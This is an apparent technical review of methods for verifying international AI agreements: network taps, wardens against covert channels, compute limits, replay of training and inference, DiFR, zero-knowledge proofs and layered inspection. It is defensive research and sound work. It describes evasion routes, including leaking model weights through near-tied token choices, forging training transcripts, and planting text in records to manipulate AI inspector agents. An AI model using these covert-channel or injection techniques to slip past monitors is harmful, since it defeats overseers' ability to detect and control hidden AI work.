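Idle chips don't need to run puzzles. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests unplugging them and confirming this with cameras or inspections. Inspectors could even have the chips removed from their racks and stacked on a table, where they can't run. If half the chips in the example were idle, running puzzles on them at full power would use about 12 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, while unplugging them would use none. However, the owner couldn't bring unplugged chips back quickly when demand rose.

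Chips in use can still have spare capacity. A chip that is waiting for memory while it generates answers can often process a few more requests with little slowdown. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that a prover could hide undeclared requests in the same batch as declared ones. Because batch size affects rounding, an exact repeat of the computation could expose the undeclared requests.

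To account for compute, Baker and colleagues propose that each signed record of work include the number of GPU-hours the work took. If the total is known, the prover can account for all of it only by disclosing every record. Cankaya and colleagues propose rerunning a sample of the declared jobs to confirm that they really took up the cluster's time.

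## Can a cluster's network traffic show what ran inside it?

Rerunning a sample of declared jobs can show that those jobs are genuine, but not that the developer declared everything. To check for undeclared jobs, the verifier needs a record that the developer didn't write, and network traffic can provide one. Undeclared work is of little use until its results leave the cluster, and if guards and sensors close off every other route, the results have to leave through a cable. The verifier can install a network tap on the cable, which is a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic.

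The taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose send the verifier only hashes. When the verifier challenges a hash, a secure facility checks whether declared work could have produced the hashed data. A prover who had sent out the weights of a secret model would have no declared work that could explain them. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps on the outside links make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the cluster but don't directly prevent the work itself. A very short result, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, might still get out undetected.

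### One request through the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues call their design a Secure Gateway Device. It sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. Messages travel in packets, each made up of some content and a header with addresses and other bookkeeping. If a customer asks the 70-billion-parameter model in the running example to summarise a contract, the following happens:

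1. Before the request arrives, the prover and the verifier prepare a stock of random numbers. They use the commit-and-reveal method from the first section, so neither side controls the result.
2. When the request reaches the gateway, a component called an active warden overwrites every header field that the sender could have chosen freely. It uses the shared random numbers, or zeros where the field is only padding, and keeps a table of the original values so that the reply can find its way back.
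3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. A hash processor hashes the content in groups of packets and sends the hashes to the verifier.
5. A server writes the summary, which goes out through the same stages.
6. The prover stores the request and the summary in full, and notes which hashes cover them.

The warden is necessary because headers can carry hidden messages. A data centre that opens a connection can normally choose from about 28,000 port numbers, so each choice could convey nearly 15 bits. The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the warden controls the timing too. The warden can't fill every field by a predictable rule, because some fields protect a connection from hijackers only if outsiders can't guess them.

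The groups of packets don't line up with customers' requests. If each hash covers 150 packets, and two answers fill 120 and 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 packets of the second. If that hash is challenged, the prover has to submit both answers. The contents of a very small group would be easy to guess from its hash, since a single token has only about 200,000 possible values. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could, within a month, work out any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about 100 packets together.

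Cankaya's system overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute builds on the same taps. It adds a manifest in which the prover states what the hashes cover, for example that one series belongs to an answer and the next to a file download. The verifier can then direct its challenges at answers, and the secure facility checks whether the labels are true. The taps don't send timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry hidden information. Instead, both sides record when each hash arrives. The hashes remain useful for as long as the prover stores the data, so the verifier can recheck old records with better software, and a cheater would have to guess what that software will be able to detect.

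### How each side checks the other's equipment

The verifier needs to know that the hashes are genuine, so it supplies the hash processor. That puts a rival's chip inside the prover's building, where it reads customers' conversations. The prover will want proof that the chip sends out only hashes.

A passive optical splitter can provide this. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light passes from one into the other. It contains no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. A splitter on the outgoing link gives the prover a copy of everything the hash processor sends. The prover already has the original data, so it can calculate the hashes itself and compare them with the copy.

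The processor could still hide a message in the timing of its signals or in small changes to the light. To prevent this, a device built by the prover receives the hashes, converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends them on according to its own schedule. But this device could alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of its output to the verifier's processor. Both sides also use splitters to check that the warden fills the headers with the agreed random numbers.

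Each side therefore has to trust only the chips it supplied. This avoids the flexHEG's problem of finding one complex chip that two rivals both consider safe. It also makes sabotage harder, because disabling the verifier's processor would leave a noticeable gap in the hashes. To avoid that gap, the prover would have to make the processor keep producing believable hashes.

Deliberate faults are harder to handle, because the verifier's processor can convey one bit by sending a wrong hash on purpose and causing a mismatch. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate. Nobody has yet worked out how a device should raise the alarm when the two sides' processors disagree, given that either side might try to block it.

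### What could still get out

Once the warden has dealt with headers and timing, the largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. A verifier tolerates mismatches caused by rounding, so a prover could hide a message in its choices between tokens that are almost equally likely. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leak this way.

If each of the 4,000 H100s in the example generates 2,000 tokens per second, the cluster produces 8 million tokens per second and, at 0.1 bits per token, could leak 800,000 bits per second. At that rate, the 140 GB of weights in a secret 70-billion-parameter model could leave in 16 days. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues put the leak at 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a terabyte in under three days. These are worst cases, in which every chip is generating answers and the prover controls all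 of them. The remedy is to repeat computations exactly, which the next section discusses.

Other leaks are far smaller. For example, a prover could send hidden information by cutting off an answer at a chosen point and blaming a hardware failure. At normal failure rates, this would leak only about 1,000 bits a day across the 200,000 GPUs. The design doesn't limit hidden messages going into the data centre, because customers can write whatever they like in a request.

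### Storage, delay and cost

The prover has to keep all the traffic it may later have to show the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each token is sent in its own packet, wrapped in about 200 bytes of standard text. They estimate that a year's traffic from 100,000 GPUs would then fill 1,260 petabytes (one petabyte is a million gigabytes), or about €22.5 million worth of hard disks. The 4,000 chips in the example would need about 50 petabytes, or €900,000 worth of disks, which is well under 1 per cent of the price of the chips. The verifier would need up to 200 petabytes to store the hashes for the larger cluster, or 2 petabytes if each hash covered 100 packets. Since the wrapping is nearly the same for every token, compression could make the prover's archive many times smaller.

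Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than disk space, since such an archive is incompatible with zero data retention.

The warden would delay traffic by roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, compared with the around 30 milliseconds a model takes to generate each token. A customer might wait up to a tenth of a second longer for the first words, which would hardly matter in a conversation.

The hardware for the taps is cheap because text takes up little bandwidth. Cankaya calculates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a group of 256 H100s, worth about $10 million, sends out less than 1 gigabit of text per second. Even if a data centre with 200,000 GPUs had 100 times as much outside traffic as this implies, the materials for its taps would cost about $885,000, or 0.01 per cent of the cost of the data centre. That figure excludes engineers, installation and guards. The taps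 also have to be very reliable. The 256 chips might earn $100,000 a day, all from answers that pass through the tap, so even a short failure could cost more than the tap's hardware.

### Taps inside the data centre

If the outside links leak too much, the verifier can add taps further in. Cankaya compares the options:

| Links | What they carry | Cost of taps as a share of the data centre | Likely coverage |
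|---|---|---|---|
| To the outside world | Requests, answers and administrators' commands | About 0.01 per cent or less | Everything |
| To storage | Training data and saved weights | 0.3 to 0.5 per cent | Possibly everything |
| Between groups of chips | Intermediate results of training and inference | 0.2 to 1.5 per cent | Random samples |

Traffic between chips identifies a computation very precisely, but there is far too much of it to store. These links also can't tolerate the delay a warden would add, so any taps would have to be passive.

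A passive tap takes some of the light that the receiver needs. The cabling maker Siemon lists a splitter meant to send 70 per cent of the light to the receiver and 30 per cent to the tap. With losses of up to 2.1 decibels on the main link and 5.8 on the tap, those shares may be as low as 62 and 26 per cent. Fast links have little light to spare, and it is not yet clear if the tap's share would need amplifying. Amodo Design is testing splitters on links whose signal changes 53 to 112 billion times per second. The results will largely determine whether taps on storage and chip-to-chip links could be ready soon at a reasonable price.

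Inside a rack, chips often communicate over copper wires, and no passive device can split the signal at these speeds. The chipmaker could modify its switches to copy some of the traffic, or a supplier could build a device that reads the signal partway along the wire. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year to reach manufacturing. Racks are also getting larger, so more traffic will stay on copper wires.

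How much the verifier needs to tap depends on the work. For inference, it can draw a perimeter around a few hundred chips and tap only the links that cross it, because each copy of a model can answer requests without the others. In training, all the copies have to exchange results, so either the perimeter has to enclose the whole cluster of 4,000 chips or the taps have to handle the heaviest traffic in the building. A larger perimeter also leaves more traffic untapped. Google can join more than 9,000 of its TPUs in one group, and an entire frontier training run could finish inside that group without sending any traffic through a tap between groups.

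Confidential computing could also make the recorded traffic unreadable. The prover normally holds the keys to its internal traffic and can hand them over along with the recorded data. If the keys exist only inside a trusted execution environment, even the owner of the servers may be unable to decrypt what the taps recorded.

### Limiting the traffic between compartments

A verifier can also limit how much data crosses the links without inspecting the data. It would divide the cluster into compartments, with fast links inside each and only slow links between them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, trace this idea to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and others for a "Fixed Set", a small group of chips that the owner can't easily connect to any others.

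The method works because training and inference need such different amounts of communication. In the usual kind of training, several copies of the model study different examples, and each works out how it would adjust the weights. The copies then average these adjustments, known as gradients, before the next step. For 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, the gradients come to

70 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 140 GB per step

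At 1 gigabyte per second, the limit in the proposal that Ansari discusses, sending the 140 gigabytes for one training step would take 140 seconds. At 1 megabyte per second, it would take 39 hours, so the 46-day run would have time for only 28 steps instead of many thousands. A server with eight H100s that generates 16,000 tokens per second would need only 32 kilobytes per second to send them, at 2 bytes per token. The standard wrapping would raise this to 3.2 megabytes per second, more than a limit of 1 megabyte per second would allow, so the operator would have to add the wrapping outside the compartment.

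Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Training two language models sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, compared with about 10 kilobytes per second for answering text queries. Generating images sent peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second at only one request every two seconds. Their proposed limit was 1 megabyte per second, so a busy image service might need a higher one.

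They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. With an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still produced bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the monitor easily detected. The researchers tested a basic version of DiLoCo and did not test newer methods that communicate even less.

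The monitor was software on the prover's own machines, so the researchers consider it trivial to fool. A physical limiter would be harder to bypass, but it would slow honest work. Loading the declared model's 140 GB of weights through it would take 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, which would confirm that the model is allowed and then pass the weights on at full speed.

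A limit doesn't stop training inside a compartment, so the size of the compartments matters. The declared run took 184,000 chip-days. A compartment of 256 chips could do the same work in about two years, while one with eight chips would need 63 years. Smaller compartments are safer, but a very large model may not fit on eight chips.

### The objection from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training look more like inference, because most of the work is generating attempts and scoring them, which is itself inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a developer could have its declared servers generate the attempts and use a small number of secret chips to learn from the best ones. The declared servers would only have to send out text, but they would have to receive updated weights. The essay originally concluded that the measures prototyped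 so far would hardly slow training.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that their limits may not work against reinforcement learning, or against methods that adjust only a small share of the weights, and leave both for later research. Small compartments partly address this, because the updated weights must reach each one through a slow link. At 100 kilobytes per second, a limit the essay considers practical, a 70-billion-parameter model would take 16 days to arrive. But the developer could use smaller models or update them less often.

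A limiter can't distinguish an attempt from an answer to a customer, since both are text. If the verifier also uses a tap to record the text and repeats some of the computations, an attempt by an undeclared model should fail the check. The developer would then have to hide the attempts among the mismatches that the verifier tolerates.

The essay names three measures and expects any one of them to make training impractical with today's methods:

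- accounting for more than 95 per cent of the servers' computation or memory
- wiping the servers' memory every few minutes, before new weights can finish arriving
- repeating outputs so accurately that hidden messages make up less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic

The first depends on the memory challenges and timed puzzles of the previous section, which researchers have not yet made work alongside normal use. The second looks out of reach for now, since Amodo estimated that wiping a single server would take 43 minutes. The third is closer but still requires a large improvement. Cankaya and colleagues estimate a leak of 0.1 bits per token. A token can carry at most about 17 bits, so the leak is more than 0.5 per cent of that, over 50 times the target.

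An author's note added later to the essay is more hopeful. It says that people developing verification could produce these measures at short notice, and that memory accounting and repeated outputs in particular would probably work. It estimates that such measures would hold back training for at least a year while developers looked for training methods that need less communication. That estimate would not hold if AI systems could find such methods quickly.

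### From design to working device

Cankaya and colleagues first published the gateway design in April 2026, and it still needed testing in hardware when they presented it at a conference later that year. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while the outside traffic in the example would be about 12,800 megabits per second. Parts of the design already run much faster in other systems. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to tap and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a programmable switch. Cankaya would prefer that rival states use a warden with its logic fixed in circuits, but nobody has made one.

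In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin reported that Amodo and another group, Ulyssean, had built prototype taps, and that Amodo had also built a prototype limiter for the trays that hold servers. These components are useful, but they don't form a complete gateway in which two hostile parties check each other's equipment.

Even a perfect gateway would miss data that leaves some other way. The prover owns the building and could send signals by radio, through the power cables or as changes in temperature, or have someone carry out a disk. In Cankaya's plan, inspectors would continuously monitor who enters, which equipment they touch, the cables to the taps and the outside of the building. Sensors would check for suspicious radio signals and sound. Filters and jammers wouldn't have to block every signal to keep the 70-billion-parameter model's weights from getting out, because at 1,000 bits per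 second that would take 35 years. A short message, however, would need only seconds.

The verifier must also be able to explain the traffic that the gateway records. Cankaya notes that much of it is unrelated to AI, including file transfers, administrators' sessions and messages that coordinate the servers. The plan requires nearly all outgoing data to follow from declared activity, so that inspectors can reproduce that data. Nobody has published a detailed breakdown of the traffic entering and leaving an AI data centre, so it is hard to say how much a prover would have to change to meet this requirement.

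## How can a declared computation be checked afterwards?

A tap or a memory test gives the verifier a hash of what a cluster sent or stored. Someone then has to establish that the declared work produced the hashed data. The most direct way is replay, which means repeating a sample of the work. Shavit's 2023 proposal applies replay to training.

### From a chip's log to a training record

Shavit links each chip to the training run it took part in:

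1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's firmware pauses its work and copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. The chip keeps a hash of this snapshot where only the firmware can write.
2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of every run. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the full weights saved at regular intervals.
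3. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the logged hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer identifies the transcript it belongs to, and the verifier repeats parts of that transcript to confirm that it leads to those weights.
5. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier checks whether the run broke any rules, such as a limit on training compute.

The snapshots have to come at random moments because a developer who knew the schedule could load innocent weights just beforehand.

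Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 4,000 of them, as many as in the running example, for 30 days after the run has passed the legal limit. At one snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that a chip logs at least one in that time is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. About 3.8 per cent of the owner's chips therefore hold evidence. For a 90 per cent chance of finding one, the number of chips to inspect is

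n = ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 0.038) ≈ 60

Detecting a secret run on 400 chips would take about 605 inspections. Using fewer chips for longer would barely help the developer hide it, because inspectors return every month.

Snapshots from before a run reached the limit don't prove that the run exceeded it, since the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's method is therefore guaranteed to catch only runs that reach at least twice the limit. Shavit suggests that a verifier who wants to catch smaller runs set a lower threshold.

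Several companies could also pool their chips, so that each contributes only a few. The verifier would then have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculates that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

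The logging itself is less certain to work, because different programs keep the weights in different parts of memory and the firmware has to find them. Chips that run other kinds of programs, such as climate models, have no weights to log, so some chips would have to be exempt at first.

### Repeating part of a training run

Step 4 borrows from "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model. The verifier picks a checkpoint W_i, trains from there on the recorded data for k steps, and compares its own result W′ with the developer's next checkpoint. It accepts the segment if the distance between the two is below a small tolerance ε:

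‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

The cost depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. In the running example, each one takes up to 1.1 terabytes, because replay also needs the running averages that training keeps for each weight. If 5 per cent of the segments are false, 59 random replays have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them:

| Time between checkpoints | Storage for the 46-day run | Chip-hours for 59 replays | Share of the original compute |
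|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.2 petabytes | 236,000 | 5.3 per cent |
| 10 minutes | 7.4 petabytes | 39,300 | 0.9 per cent |
| 1 minute | 74 petabytes | 3,900 | 0.09 per cent |

But a forged transcript may be false in only one place. A developer could join the start of an innocent run to the end of a forbidden one, and only the segment at the join would fail a replay. With checkpoints every ten minutes, 59 random replays would include that segment less than 1 per cent of the time. The weights would probably change more than usual there, so the verifier should look for suspicious segments as well as sampling at random. Researchers have found ways to forge records in earlier proof-of-learning schemes.

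Shavit's problem is harder than the one those schemes addressed, because a developer hiding a forbidden run has the true transcript to work from, while an outsider who falsely claims to have trained a model has only the finished weights. The developer may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the run itself. Shavit describes a verification method by J, the most time a check can take, and F, the least time in which a forger could reliably produce a transcript that passes. A good method has a small J and a large F. Shavit offers no method with a proven F and leaves finding one to later research.

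Some rules would make forgery harder. If the initial weights have to come from a known random-number generator and a short seed, a developer can't present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. The developer could also commit to the data and settings before training, so that it couldn't choose them later to fit a snapshot. Committing to data in advance doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which creates its data during training. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret.

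### Allowing for small differences

The tolerance ε allows for rounding differences, but cheating that changes the result by less than ε goes undetected. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) narrows the tolerance for inference by removing another source of variation, the deliberate randomness in a model's answers.

A language model gives each possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. But the noise comes from a generator that always gives the same numbers for the same seed. If the provider and the verifier agree on the seed, the verifier can add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token. In the tests, over 98 per cent of tokens matched. For the rest, the verifier calculates

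δ = z(verifier's token) − z(provider's token)

where z is the verifier's score for a token, including the noise. If the verifier picks "know" with a total of 12.31 and the provider wrote "have", which scores 12.30, then δ is only 0.01 and rounding is a likely explanation. A gap of 3 would be suspicious. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with results from computers known to be honest. It can process a finished answer all at once, often three to five times faster than a model writes one.

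Karvonen and colleagues tested two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, generating about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups. Some set-ups were honest but used different GPUs or software. Others departed from the declared settings. With a false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent, near-perfect detection took roughly this many tokens:

| Departure from the declared set-up | Tokens needed |
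|---|---|
| Weights shortened from 16 bits to 4 | 100 to 500 |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 |
| Stored intermediate results shortened to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Slightly more randomness (a "temperature" of 1.1 instead of 1.0) | A few thousand |

The last result requires the verifier's equipment to match the provider's, at least for the largest model. When the honest examples for that model came from a mixture of GPUs, the basic test could no longer reliably detect the change in temperature, although other ways of combining the scores could. One honest software package differed from the others by about as much as the 8-bit shortcut did, so the researchers left it out of the main results. A verifier who had to accept every honest set-up would also have to accept some shortcuts.

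A second version of the method compares the model's intermediate results, which the provider condenses into a short fingerprint. It detects 4-bit weights from two tokens. However, it shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could write any text and then run it through the declared model to get a valid fingerprint.

These error rates are good enough for a customer checking whether a provider is using a cheaper model. They are less adequate for a government looking for messages hidden in choices between nearly tied tokens, because those choices keep δ very small.

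### Matching every digit

Cankaya argues that verifiers don't need the tolerance, because common inference programs give identical results whenever the conditions, including the batch size, are identical. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that, in smaller models that turn text into lists of numbers, changing the batch size shifted the numbers by up to about 10^−4 in 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU.

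For an exact replay, according to Cankaya's working draft, the prover has to record:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the work was split across chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while the model is running, so the ongoing record can be as short as one number per step. For some software, the prover would have to record whole batches, which Cankaya offers as an alternative. In one 8-bit program that *Signed but Steerable* tested, for example, the output for a text changed by up to 0.03 depending on which other texts were in the batch. Exact replay also fails if the GPU adds numbers in whatever order its parallel parts finish.

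The verifier doesn't need the same GPU to replay a computation exactly. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs, and demonstrated it on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3 4B. Cankaya has not optimised this proof of concept for speed. In *Hawkeye* (2026), Badash, Boneh and colleagues likewise reproduce an Nvidia GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, for both training and inference. Exact replay makes rounding errors evidence of which hardware and software did the work, and the verifier no longer has to tolerate mismatches.

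In training, the chips also have to combine their results in a fixed order, which takes time. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured the delay for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Training was 1.6 per cent slower with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent slower with texts of 8,192. In large models, each layer is often split across the GPUs in a server, which then have to add their results together. The best fixed-order setting cut the communication speed for these sums by 64 per cent. They propose writing special software to avoid this loss.

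Hardware faults are another problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent error (a wrong result that the machine doesn't notice) per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At those rates, the 4.4 million chip-hours in the running example would contain 44 to 440 errors. With checkpoints every ten minutes, 59 exact replays of an honest run could encounter as many as four of them. With checkpoints every minute, the expected number falls below one. No test yet reliably distinguishes these errors from deliberate changes.

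### An isolated room in the data centre

Whoever repeats a computation needs the weights and the training data or customers' conversations. Shavit would use a cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside. Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever agree on such a machine. The working draft instead puts three small clusters in a guarded area of the prover's data centre, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The whole installation might fill only three racks. A check would go as follows:

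1. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to check, over a link that carries data only one way.
2. The prover supplies the original data and the recorded settings.
3. Each cluster confirms that the data matches the hashes, then repeats the computation.
4. Each cluster checks the work against the agreed rules, such as a list of approved models.
5. The clusters compare verdicts, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

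The verdict can be as short as a list of the hashes that passed. If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the check outright. If the replay gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the settings may be wrong, a machine may be faulty or the claim may be false. They also investigate if the clusters get different results from each other. Rounding alone could cause this when the clusters use different chips, which is another reason to want exact replay.

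Chips fast enough to run a large model are too complex for even one party to be sure it can trust them. Cankaya therefore has each party control its GPUs with a much simpler device. This device gives the GPUs the inputs but not the answer the prover claimed, so a sabotaged GPU can't just repeat that answer. The device then compares the GPUs' output with the claimed answer.

Cankaya suggests that AI "inspector agents" could read the records to judge whether someone used an approved model for a banned purpose. In one such scheme, Agentic Witnessing, the agent can answer only true, false, unsure or error, which limits what it can reveal. But the prover might manipulate the agent by planting text in the records.

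CIVET, a precedent from arms control, analyses radiation measurements from nuclear warheads and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. Replaying a language model takes far more complex machinery, and some of the verifier's computers would handle the prover's secrets. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The draft leaves open how to supply the room with power securely, and whether each data centre should have its own room or send encrypted data to a shared one.

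### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would make the room unnecessary, because no computer of the verifier's would ever handle the secret data. The prover uses its own machines to create a proof of a statement of the form

"I know a w such that C(x, w) = y"

Here C is a public computation, such as running a model of a known design. Its input is x, its output is y, and the secret w includes the weights. The verifier can check the proof but learns nothing about w beyond what x and y already reveal. Most proof systems for AI hide the weights but not the model's design.

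Creating a proof takes far more computation than the work it is about. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system from 2024, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, the pass itself takes

2 × (13 × 10^9) × 2,048 ≈ 5.3 × 10^13 FLOP

An A100 has a peak of about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so at 40 per cent utilisation it would need about 0.4 seconds to run the computation. The proof took about 1,900 times as long.

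Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, and conclude that the method is impractical. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. Cankaya assumes that one proof can cover the finished answer in a single pass, which would take about 13 minutes.

The verifier also needs proofs for only a random sample of answers. One GPU can create about 108 proofs a day, at 803 seconds each. Cankaya calculates that setting aside 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 would provide enough proofs to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than 0.028 per cent of a day's answers were false.

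Proofs take longer for larger models, and Cankaya assumes that proving time grows with the square root of model size, as it did in zkLLM's tests. A proof for the 70-billion-parameter model in the running example would then take about 31 minutes, and ten GPUs could create 464 proofs a day, enough to rule out a false share above 0.65 per cent. But the computation grows in direct proportion to model size, so the square-root rule can't hold indefinitely. If proving time also grew in direct proportion, ten GPUs would create only 200 proofs a day, enough to rule out a false share above 1.5 per cent.

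Systems such as zkLLM work with whole numbers, while GPUs round fractions at every step, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one the GPU did. This barely affects the quality of the answers, but the numbers don't match exactly, so the verifier must again allow a tolerance. Cankaya considers imitating a GPU's rounding inside a proof an open problem.

### Proving a frontier training run

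Training is harder to prove than inference because the proof also has to cover the backward pass and the changes to the weights. VeriLoRA, a system presented in 2026, takes about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one step for a 13-billion-parameter model. It covers only a light form of fine-tuning and replaces the GPU's arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. For full training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the computation required by about 500,000.

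In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that a training run could be checked with an overhead of only 2 to 10 per cent for the developer. The developer would first publish a hash of the model's design, the training data and the initial weights. During training, the chips would hash intermediate results at every step, and taps would hash the traffic between servers. An auditor would later pick a step, and the developer would rerun it on ordinary GPUs and prove that a random sample of the resulting numbers followed from the hashed ones. The proof would also cover the GPU's rounding.

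Most of the saving comes from sampling. A layer's output may contain tens of millions of numbers, but the proof would cover only 4,605 from each of the main multiplications. If 1 per cent of the numbers were wrong, the chance of missing every error would be 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20. The auditor would also challenge only some of the steps. The factor of 500,000 is for proving everything, so part of the difference comes from proving only a sample.

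Such a scheme could expose the fraud described earlier, in which a developer trains on 25 trillion tokens but declares 15 trillion. Two-fifths of the training batches would then contain data that was not in the declared set. If the auditor checked the data in ten random batches, the chance of catching at least one would be

P = 1 − (15/25)^10 ≈ 99.4 per cent

The estimate of 2 to 10 per cent is for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a training budget of $100 million. Only its largest component comes from a measurement:

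| Cost | Share of the training budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating in a fixed order | 1.6 to 8.2 per cent | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5 to 1.5 per cent | Estimate for software still to be optimised |
| Creating proofs for sampled steps | About 0.33 per cent | Estimate |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1 per cent | Estimate |

The measured model had about 1/58 as many parameters as the target. By the same estimates, proving one full training step, which takes about a second to run, would take 1,024 GPUs seven hours.

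Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in a GPU's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a first target of just 1 million parameters and call this the riskiest part of the plan, because failure would force them to redesign the whole method. Their design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that send each token to only a few sub-networks. They list 13 open problems and estimate that a proof of concept ready for deployment would take about 36 months, until mid-2029.

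## How would the methods fit together in an agreement between states?

Replays and proofs test what a state declares. A state could declare one training run honestly and carry out another on undeclared chips. An agreement therefore needs a combination of methods that leaves no easy way to cheat.

### Four goals

Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They divide the verifier's task into four goals:

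- **Declared uses are accurate.** The state really did the training or inference it describes.
- **Declared uses obey the rules.** A state might describe a forbidden run truthfully and hope that nobody notices.
- **Known clusters have no undeclared uses.**
- **No hidden clusters exist.** These could be secret sites, secret rooms in declared data centres, or many small groups of chips that work together.

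If the verifier achieves all four, the state can't have broken the rules on a large scale. Changing the rules would mainly change the tests for whether declared uses obey them, and the rest of the system could stay the same. To enforce a ban on releasing untested models, the verifier would run safety tests on declared models. To enforce a limit on military models, it might look for weapons data in the training set.

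### Six layers

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle achieve all four goals by itself. Three of them are technical:

| Layer | Declared uses are accurate | Declared uses obey the rules | No undeclared uses | No hidden clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their work | Chips sign test results | Chips count their records, so the owner can't discard any | Chips refuse forbidden work |
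| Network taps | Trusted computers compare traffic with the declaration | Trusted computers test the declared models | Traffic reveals work that nobody declared | Inspectors track chips from factory to destruction |
| Power meters and other sensors | Trusted computers replay samples | Trusted computers test the declared models | Readings reveal more work than the state declared | Sealed servers refuse forbidden work |

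The last two entries in the final column are interchangeable, since either method could belong to either layer.

The other three layers rely mainly on people, and each can serve every goal. In a whistleblower programme, employees could read what their employer had declared and report anything false. Regular in-person meetings with the verifier would make it harder for a government to silence them. In interviews, employees might give away a violation by contradicting one another. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. National intelligence, the remaining layer, doesn't need the other state's consent. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the US and China to watch each other.

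These layers work best when many people know about a violation. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each person on a project of that size had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a team of 20. A state could choose a small, loyal team and keep it under surveillance. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

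### Why several layers are better than one

Suppose a state secretly trains a model in a declared data centre. Network taps have a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, power sensors 40 per cent and whistleblowers 30 per cent. If the three layers are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

The chance of detection is therefore 79 per cent, much higher than for any one layer.

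But failures may be correlated. Both the taps and the sensors need trusted computers to analyse their data, and a flaw in those computers could disable both layers. If the sensors caught only violations that the taps would have caught anyway, the chance of detection would fall to 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65 per cent. If the whistleblowers also reported only violations that the taps would have caught, it would fall to 50 per cent.

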